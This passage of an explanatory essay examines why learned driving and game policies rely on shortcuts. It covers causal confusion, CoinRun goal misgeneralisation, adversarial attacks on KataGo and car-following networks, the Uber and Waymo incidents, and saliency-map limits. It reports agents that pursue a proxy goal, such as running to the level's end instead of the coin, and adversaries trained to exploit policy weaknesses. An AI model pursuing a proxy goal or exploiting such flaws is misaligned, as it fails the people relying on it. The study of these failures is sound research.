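Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers instead groups explanations by whether they cover a whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. The horizon example shows why sequences need their own group, since a list of important inputs at one moment cannot describe ten seconds of driving. Other surveys divide the field differently, and Saulières finds no consensus on which scheme to adopt. Two methods described as explaining a policy may therefore explain different things, in which case comparing them directly would make little sense.

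The most useful explanation also depends on who needs it. Vouros points out that developers need to understand an algorithm's inner workings, while operators need to judge when to trust the system and when to take control. A list of the weights that contributed most to a braking decision might help a developer find a fault, but it would hardly help a driver who has two seconds to decide whether to take the wheel.

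## How does a policy come to rely on the wrong information?

Suppose two policies learn by reinforcement learning to cross junctions in a simulator. At every junction another car waits ahead, and it moves off as soon as the light turns green. The light policy goes when the light is green, while the follower policy goes when the car ahead moves. In training, both wait at every red light and go at every green one, so they earn the same return. Training only adjusts a policy to increase its return, so it does not favour the light policy over the follower policy.

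On some real roads, drivers may turn right on red. The car ahead then moves off while the light is still red, and the follower policy drives straight into the crossing traffic. Suppose this happens at one junction in 1,000, and that the reward is 1 for crossing safely and −100 for a crash:

| | Light policy | Follower policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per junction in training | 1 | 1 |
| Average reward per junction in use | 1 | 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899 |
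| Crashes per 1,000 junctions in use | 0 | 1 |

Engineers could easily miss this fault. The follower policy has a 61% chance of crossing 500 real junctions without a crash, and engineers would have to test it on about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If they test only in the simulator, they will never see a crash caused by this fault, because the two cues always agree there.

The movement of the car ahead is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not why the action is right. Robots that learn from demonstrations can learn shortcuts too. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, which works until somebody moves the bowl. For this reason, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues,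 2021) argues that prediction scores alone cannot fully characterise what a driving network has learned.

### Copying the driver's last action

Imitation learning is especially prone to the shortcut of predicting a driver's next action from her last one, because the two are usually similar. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a thought experiment, which people sometimes cite as an experimental result. A network sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. If the developers cover the dashboard, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians in the road instead, and it drives better even though it has less information.

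Training would not correct the mistake, because copying the light almost always matches what the driver does. Suppose the camera takes ten images per second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The light comes on one image after she starts braking and goes off one image after she stops. A policy that copies the light is then wrong in only 2 of 600 images, so it is 99.7% accurate. However, one of those two images shows the moment when braking has to begin. On the road, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, and the policy brakes only if the light is on, so the car never brakes.

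The pedestrian causes the driver to brake, and braking turns on the light. Causal confusion occurs when a policy depends on something that merely accompanies the expert's action, like the light, instead of on the action's cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls this the "latching problem", because the policy latches on to traces of earlier actions.

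de Haan and colleagues tested the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari video games. They added the expert's previous action to the network's input, in the games as a small number on the screen. With this extra information, the policies needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the number on screen predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not trained on, but it scored lower when it played the game itself.

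De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another team's results from the driving game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than one that did not. When the two networks drove, the one with the past path covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though the collision figures varied widely. De Haan and colleagues attributed the worse driving to causal confusion, but the team that ran the experiment had not.

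### Cars that stop and do not start again

A similar shortcut can leave a car stuck at a green light. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in the CARLA simulator to imitate an expert program. When the expert's car was stopped at a red light, it was almost always still stopped a moment later. The networks received the car's speed as an input, so they could learn that a speed of zero means no throttle. Some of them stopped the car and did not move off again, which the researchers called the inertia problem. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car had not tried to use the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

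Codevilla and colleagues compared networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and found that the share of episodes that failed in this way rose with the amount of training data. In most conditions, the networks trained on 10 hours drove best. Ordinary driving consists mostly of a few simple behaviours, so each additional hour added many examples of them and few new situations.

As a partial remedy, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. This encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free space and to depend less on the speed input, though some cars still failed to restart. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

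### Playing well for the wrong reasons

Someone watching a policy may be unable to tell that it relies on a shortcut. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) deliberately added a shortcut to three Atari games, a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen whose brightness showed which action a strong expert agent would most probably take. One group of agents trained with these hints. Another trained with random values in the same pixels, so it had to use the game itself. Both groups learned by copying the expert's choices, so the experiment is evidence about imitation, although the games are a standard test for reinforcement learning.

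All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but they could with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input to which a network's output is most sensitive. They also showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout. At first, 15 students thought the agent that used the hints had the more robust strategy, and 11 chose the other. After seeing the same videos with saliency maps, 18 correctly chose the other agent, 8 chose the one that used the hints, and 5 could not tell.

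Greydanus and colleagues also examined a Pong agent that had learned from rewards. It beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, using a shot the opponent could not return. While preparing this shot, its output depended mainly on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The ball and the opponent moved in a fully predictable way, so the agent could apparently win by repeating a precise series of moves. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent had adapted too closely to one opponent, but they did not test it against another.

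### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning should correct a driving policy that never brakes, because the car will crash in training, and one that never starts moving, because it will earn no reward for progress. But rewards cannot correct a shortcut that works throughout training, such as the one the follower policy uses.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. In training, it was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

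Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent in a new setting still acts capably, but it appears to pursue a different reward from the one it received in training. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

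Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability if the agent is following some rule $d$ that serves no goal. Each is an average over the possible rewards or rules, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand ($\eta$). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, one policy kept going to the place where its goal used to be, and its path was about 8 million times more probable under the goal explanation. For a policy that got stuck, the no-goal explanation was more probable. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to judge the agent's goal from its behaviour.

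In CoinRun, the agent's policy and value function learned different shortcuts, so the value function would have been a misleading guide to what the agent was pursuing. The researchers computed the value function's estimates for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The estimates were highest just before the wall, yet in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept running to the right and went through.

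A shortcut can also be a useful step towards the real goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened with a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

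Inferring a reward from people does not avoid the problem. Langosco and colleagues note that in inverse reinforcement learning, an expert's behaviour can fit several rewards that would lead to different actions in other situations. A related method infers the reward from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned this way showed causal confusion even after many comparisons.

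### Why more data may not help

A simple equation shows why the amount of data matters less than its variety. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the light is red and 0 if it is green, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the car ahead is standing still and 0 if it is moving. Suppose a policy brakes according to

$$b = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

where $b$ should be 1 at a red light and 0 at a green one. If the two cues always agree, then $x_1 = x_2$ and only the sum of the weights matters. The weights (1, 0) describe the light policy, (0, 1) the follower policy and (0.5, 0.5) a mixture, and all three fit the data perfectly. Another million junctions of the same kind would only repeat the condition $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. But at a single junction where the light is red and the car ahead moves, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so braking correctly requires $w_1 = 1$ and therefore $w_2 = 0$.

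A deep network is more flexible than this equation and may treat one unusual junction as an exception, so it usually needs more than one. The CoinRun experiments suggest roughly how many. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed at random, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, because it often picked up the coin in passing rather than seeking it out.

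Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more variation reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to collect coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level. But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and these agents kept using its location as a shortcut until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

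These researchers knew which shortcut to break. When developers do not, they can intervene on the policy's inputs to find out which ones matter. de Haan and colleagues did this for their imitation policies in the following steps:

1. They trained one network to work with any combination of its inputs switched off, so that each combination gave a different policy.
2. They let some of these policies act and recorded the total reward of each run.
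3. From the results, they estimated how much each input helped or hurt, and used this to choose which policies to try next.
4. They kept the combination of inputs with the best estimate.

In Pong, the network received a summary of the screen in 30 numbers. These could be combined in $2^{30}$, or about a billion, ways, so the researchers could try only a tiny fraction of them. The final policy still depended on the ball and the paddles but not on the planted number, and it played as well as a comparable policy that had never seen that number. In the two control tasks, the method needed only tens of runs. However, the method works best if each input represents a separate fact about the scene. The researchers also tested it only in simple tasks where they had planted the shortcut themselves.

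### Shortcuts in recent driving networks

Developers usually compare driving networks by their scores on shared tests, called benchmarks. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, investigated how much a planner needs to see of the current traffic to score well. They took a planner called DrivoR, which learns from recorded driving, and replaced its camera images with stored data from earlier drives past the same place. The stored data contained the layout of the road but nothing about the current vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights. The planner also received the car's own motion and a route command. After further training with these inputs, it produced the following results:

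| Input, besides the car's own motion and the route command | NAVSIM score (out of 100) | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Data from earlier drives | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Nothing | 72.9 | 2.4% |

NAVSIM tests a planner on a single four-second plan, starting from a moment in a recorded drive. If the human driver had already begun to brake, the car's motion at that moment reveals it, much like the brake light on the dashboard. A planner without cameras can combine this cue with a remembered crosswalk and continue to brake for a pedestrian it has never seen. It also drove more cautiously than the version with cameras, which helped it avoid collisions. In Bench2Drive, each route begins with the car standing still, and the planner's actions affect the situations it faces over a much longer period.

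These results show that a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that DrivoR takes traffic into account. They do not show that it ignores traffic, because planners that have cameras may still use them properly. When Löwens and colleagues inserted extra vehicles in another simulator to create dangerous situations, the planner with stored data scored 28.1, compared with 53.8 for the version with cameras.

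A more direct test is to change one cue and see whether the driving changes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar change, such as a different obstacle or a missing sign. The success rates of seven recent driving models were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes. The success rate of SimLingo, the camera-based network that learned by imitation, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. A rule-based program that the researchers had extended to handle the new situations succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were solvable.

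Some models depended more on the objects that usually surround an obstacle than on the obstacle itself. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, scored 100 on a measure that combines driving score and success rate when it had to drive around a construction site. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, its score fell to 0. PlanT receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so errors in detecting them cannot explain the failure. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, reacted to a different cue, and its score fell from 33.15 to 0 when the main warning sign was missing. PlanT's dependence on cones also made it swerve around a single mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone might stand, although the mailbox was not in its way.

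The models handled some unfamiliar scenes well. In scenes where they only had to slow down or stop for something that looked unusual, the combined score of the four strongest models fell by an average of just 7.2%. Three of the four still stopped properly when the researchers partly covered stop signs with snow or stickers.

Training on a network's own mistakes can reduce these failures. Zhong and colleagues raised SimLingo's success rate on the changed Fail2Drive routes from 55% to 66% by training it on expert corrections of its mistakes, even though the corrections came from standard CARLA routes. They designed the corrections to prevent collisions, not to remove particular shortcuts, and the overall success rate does not show whether the network still depends on signs and cones.

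## Why does opacity become dangerous in edge cases?

The researchers who discovered PlanT 2.0's dependence on traffic cones found it only because they thought of removing the cones. An edge case is a rare situation that the training data contain seldom or never, and on a real road nobody chooses when it will happen. The argument that opacity makes edge cases dangerous has four premises:

1. Training covers only some of the situations a policy will meet.
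2. A high return in those situations does not determine what the policy will do in the others.
3. Tests mostly sample the same common situations.
4. Without knowing what the policy computes, nobody can infer what it will do elsewhere.

If all four are true, a policy can have an excellent record and still contain a serious fault that nobody foresees. Opacity removes one way of finding the fault before someone gets hurt, although it doesn't create the fault.

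Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that training data are limited while reality has infinitely many cases, so a learned driving policy is always unprepared for some of them. Its value estimates may also be inaccurate where data are sparse. Simulation helps only partly, because even a simulator as fast as GIGAFLOW contains only the kinds of events its programmers included.

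A model may still respond well to an unfamiliar situation, even though its training does not determine what it will do there. In the Fail2Drive tests, the strongest models coped well when they only had to stop for something that looked unusual.

### A rare accident barely changes the score

Suppose a hazard occurs once in a million episodes, and a policy that is not prepared for it has an accident with a penalty of 1,000. A precaution, such as slowing slightly at every blind corner, would prevent the accident but costs 0.01 per episode in lost time:

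| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution per episode | 0 | 0.01 |
| Expected accident penalty per episode | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001 | 0 |
| Total expected cost per episode | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Accidents per million episodes | 1 | 0 |

The careful policy scores 0.009 lower, so training that works perfectly will remove the precaution. A team that compares the two policies by average return will also choose the more dangerous one.

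Part of the problem is that the penalty is too small. If the precaution lowers the reward by 0.01 because it delays the car by one second, a penalty of 1,000 makes the accident equivalent to 100,000 seconds of delay, or about 28 hours. Few people would accept a serious injury to avoid that delay. The developers can raise the penalty, and above 10,000 the expected reward is higher with the precaution than without it.

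Raising the penalty for a hazard does not help if the hazard never occurs in training, because the policy then learns the same behaviour whether the penalty is 1,000 or 10 million. A hazard with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each episode has a 90% chance of never occurring in 100,000 episodes and a 37% chance of never occurring in a million.

Developers can instead penalise the risky situations that come before an accident, which are much more common. Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) did this in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, for junctions where an obstacle hides part of the crossing road. They describe the usual reward as a large penalty for a collision, such as −200, and a bonus for crossing successfully, such as 100. This reward can favour surprising risks. For example, with an assumed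 discount factor of 0.99 and two decisions per second, which is their rate, crossing at once with a 1% chance of a crash is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = 97. Waiting five seconds and then crossing safely is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.

The researchers' own reward assumes that a hidden car is approaching from the edge of the visible area at the highest speed allowed there. The agent loses reward whenever it could neither stop before the hidden car's path nor clear that path in time. In simulation, the resulting policy acted more safely than one trained with the collision-based reward and was less overcautious than a rule-based policy. But this remedy depends on designers anticipating the risk, as the researchers did with hidden cars.

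### How small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. It can come from outside, as when a car trained in California drives in snow, or from the policy's own actions. Suppose an imitation-trained car drifts 20 centimetres from the centre of its lane. The drivers in its training recordings were seldom that far off centre, so the network has had few examples of steering back. Its next action is less reliable and may take the car still further from anything in the recordings.

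A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. A policy makes $T$ decisions, and while it remains in familiar situations it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each one. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake, and every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at the start then spoils all $T$ decisions, one at the next step spoils $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is roughly

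$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this comes to about 5. If the policy could recover at once from each mistake, it would make only $\varepsilon T = 0.1$ wrong decisions on average. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a more general upper limit on the extra cost of imitation, $\varepsilon T^2$, which is 10 in this example. Because the limit grows with the square of $T$, doubling the length of a drive can quadruple the cost.

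Real imitation policies usually do better than this limit, because many small errors on the road are easy to correct. But the limit explains why accuracy on recordings can be misleading, since the policy that recovers from its errors and the policy that doesn't are both 99.9% accurate on the expert's own drives.

Training a policy on its own simulated driving, as CLEAR and the corrected version of SimLingo did, removes part of the problem, because the policy learns to return to its lane after it drifts. But this training can't prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and the road, such as pedestrians who react differently or kinds of obstacle that nobody modelled.

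### What ordinary tests miss

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, tested how much a normal driving test can miss. They used two published networks designed to keep a car two seconds behind another on a motorway. One had been trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation. Each had completed ten hours of simulated testing, including emergency manoeuvres and slippery roads, without a collision. In those tests, the imitation policy appeared to be the safer of the two.

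The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controlled the car ahead. It earned more reward the closer the following car came, but it could not brake or accelerate harder than the lead car in the earlier tests, and it had to stay within a fixed speed range. For each range, they trained the adversary five times, with 2,500 runs of up to five minutes each time. The table shows the average number of collisions per 2,500 runs:

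| Speed range of the car ahead | Imitation policy | Reinforcement learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s (as in the policies' training) | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

In total, the imitation policy had 11,227 collisions and the reinforcement learning policy had 16. The ordinary tests had therefore missed serious faults and ranked the two policies in the wrong order. The imitation policy crashed often even at speeds that appeared in its training data, so an edge case can be an unusual sequence of ordinary speeds.

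These figures are not estimates of accident rates, because few real drivers try to make the car behind hit them. They also do not prove that reinforcement learning produces safer policies, because the reinforcement learning network had a memory and received the car's acceleration as an input, while the imitation network had neither.

The experiment also weakens the premise that nobody can predict an opaque policy's behaviour. Kuutti and colleagues found the flaw in the imitation policy by watching its collisions, without interpreting any weights. The policy kept accelerating whenever it was more than two seconds behind the car ahead, even if that car was braking. Suppose it is travelling at 30 metres per second, 75 metres behind a car that has slowed to 12. At its own speed, it would take 2.5 seconds to cover the gap, so it accelerates, although it would hit the other car in about four seconds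 even if both speeds stayed the same.

Such a search can miss faults. Each adversary tended to settle on one way of causing collisions, and this differed between training runs. When the lead car could drive at 17 to 35 metres per second, the first collision with the reinforcement learning policy came after an average of 2,451 of the 2,500 runs, so a slightly shorter search might have found none.

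### A superhuman program with a simple weakness

A policy can also be far better than any human on average and still have a fault that a human can exploit. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned mainly by reinforcement learning from games against itself, and it also searches ahead before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human.

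The adversaries won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. In the best-known of these "cyclic" attacks, KataGo builds a ring-shaped group of stones and fails to protect it from capture. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help.

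*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the cyclic attack: training on hand-constructed positions that show the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the cyclic one. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples but not the general principle that a ring-shaped group can be in danger.

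KataGo's average results were accurate, but they came from games against opponents who were trying to play well and who rarely steered towards these positions. An average reflects only the mix of situations it was calculated from. Unlike an adversarial Go opponent, other road users are not searching for the policy's weakest point, but a large fleet still meets many situations by chance. If it makes a million trips a month, it will meet a hazard that occurs once in a million trips about once a month.

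### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, published its findings in 2019.

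The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it failed to recognise that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops.

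The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and its supervision of operators. Its findings do not describe a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The system may have used learned networks to classify objects, but the worst faults were human design decisions that investigators could each explain in a sentence. The crash supports the premise that designers fail to foresee some situations, but it is poor evidence that opacity is dangerous.

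### Waymo and the stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too early. According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, the cars had long had features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

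Neither feature was unreasonable on its own. The older one caused no such behaviour until engineers changed the prediction method, so the fault lay in how the two worked together. Waymo's filing does not mention reinforcement learning or disclose which of these components were learned, or how.

The filing also shows that a company can sometimes trace a fault in complex driving software quickly. The first known event was on 22 September, and engineers had identified the cause by the end of October. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

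The violations continued after the update. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further cases in Austin, Texas, on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. By then the city's school district had recorded 24 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, out of more than 7,000 by all vehicles. A school police official pointed out that about 98% of those cited did not receive a second citation. That comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's chief safety officer says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and claims that they do better around them than human drivers. Outsiders can't check that claim without the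 rate of violations per encounter for both groups.

At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. In the 12 January incident, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Because the car had stopped in the right place and asked the right question, this incident provides little evidence about opaque software. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

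Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case from 25 March. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. NHTSA wants to find out what caused them and whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

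A car is unlikely to encounter a stopped school bus on any one trip, but a fleet encounters them every day, and the law on them is clear. If a company can have this much trouble with a situation it knows about, its record on familiar hazards is only limited evidence that its cars will handle unknown ones safely.

### Readable rules also fail

Defenders of learned policies can point out that written rules, however clear, also fail in situations their designers did not foresee. The three-second braking rule does not account for a car that is about to cut in, and Uber's one-second delay was a readable rule that made a fatal crash worse.

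The usual reply is that engineers can find and correct faults in a readable system. They could find Uber's delay in the code, remove it and work out which other decisions would change. Suppose the car-following policy's flaw had been a written rule, "accelerate if the gap is more than two seconds". An engineer could add "unless the car ahead is much slower", and the correction would apply at every speed. To correct the network, she would have to retrain it on examples and then test whether it had learned the general rule or only those examples. Retraining KataGo on examples of attacks did not teach it a general defence.

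This reply holds for a small set of rules but is weaker for a large system. Waymo found and corrected a specific cause of its school-bus fault, but its cars kept passing buses. Even if engineers can read each component, the more components a system has, the harder it is to know that a correction prevents every way the same mistake could happen.

A company can also reduce the danger before it understands a fault by narrowing its operational design domain. Waymo did this twice in 2026. A notice from NHTSA (2026) describes a fault that could make its cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather restrictions while it was still developing a full remedy. In the other case, according to NHTSA, cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA (2026) says the company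 restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and resuming freeway trips on 25 June. Such restrictions work for both opaque and readable systems, but a company has to know which conditions to exclude, and Waymo restricted freeway driving only after incidents on the road.

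## What can be found out by examining a trained policy?

Examining a trained network may let engineers find its faults before an incident exposes them. Some methods need only its inputs and outputs, while others read or change the numbers inside it.

These methods also differ in what they can show. The follower policy, for example, waits at a junction until the car ahead moves. If an engineer blurs that car in the image and the policy's output changes, she has shown that the output is sensitive to those pixels, though not necessarily to what a person sees in them. If she finds a number inside the network that is high whenever the car ahead stands still, she has found a correlation, but the policy may not use that number. If she makes the car ahead move while the light stays red, and the policy drives off, she has shown that the car's movement causes the decision.

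### Blurring part of the picture

Saliency maps measure sensitivity. To make them, Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small patch of a game image at a time. A grey square would also hide the patch, but it would add edges and colours to which the network might respond. The altered image is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $I$ is the original image, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is highest at the centre of the patch and falls towards 0 away from it. The saliency of the patch is half the squared change in the policy's output:

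$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(u_a - u'_a\right)^2$$

Here $u_a$ is the network's raw score for action $a$ given the original image, and $u'_a$ is its score given the altered one. The network then converts these scores into probabilities.

Suppose a driving network gives braking a score of 2 and holding speed a score of 1. Blurring the car ahead changes the scores to 0.5 and 1.5, so the saliency is ½ × (1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.25. Blurring a roadside tree changes them to 1.9 and 1.1, so the saliency is 0.01. The map would be bright at the car and dark at the tree.

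Squaring removes the direction of the change, so the map does not show whether the car made braking more or less likely. A patch can also be salient without affecting the choice. If blurring it raises both scores by 1, its saliency is 1, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

Greydanus and colleagues made separate saliency maps for the policy and the value function of reinforcement learning agents. In Space Invaders, the policy's map highlighted a particular alien before the agent shot at it, which suggested that the agent was aiming rather than firing at random. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the value function's map highlighted one end of the wall as the agent began to tunnel through it.

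In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how well researchers support interpretations like these. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then trained their own agents with rewards and tested three such explanations. They used versions of two Atari games that let them change the scene itself. Moving the bricks produces an ordinary game image, unlike blurring, which produces one the game would never show.

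The first explanation was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they shifted them to the right, it became more salient. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended heavily on location, so the saliency map was poor evidence that the agent had a general strategy of aiming at tunnels.

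In Amidar, where the player crosses a maze while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, yet the saliency of the score followed almost the same pattern as before. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it.

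Measurements over 1,000 frames of Amidar did not support the idea that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, although these also seemed more salient than distant ones. The correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across five enemies, and moving an enemy closer or further away had almost no effect on its saliency.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, which researchers should then test by other means. Their experiments covered only two games and one training algorithm, so the results do not show how often such explanations are wrong. Saliency maps exposed the shortcut in the hint-pixel experiment, but those pixels had only one possible meaning. If a saliency map highlights a car, the policy could be responding to the car's distance, brake lights, colour or position in the image.

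A second network can also produce a map. Duckietown's *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Visual Policies* describes a method that trains such a network to hide as much of the image as possible while the agent still acts as before. Researchers at Tsinghua University tested it on Atari games and in a driving simulator. A successful mask shows that the visible parts are enough to produce the action, but the agent may still be using them in a way nobody has guessed.

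### Finding the moments that matter

An engineer with hours of recorded driving needs to know which moments to examine. State importance ranks them by the difference between the highest and lowest action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the motorway scene, slowing down is worth 3.5. If the worst action, speeding up, is worth 1.0, the scene has an importance of 2.5. On an empty road, the values might range only from 4.3 to 4.5, giving an importance of 0.2.

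Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, applied this measure to a taxi policy trained with deep Q-learning. They called a state critical if its importance was at least 100, and found 22 such states among the 206 they examined. The threshold is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward would roughly double every state's importance.

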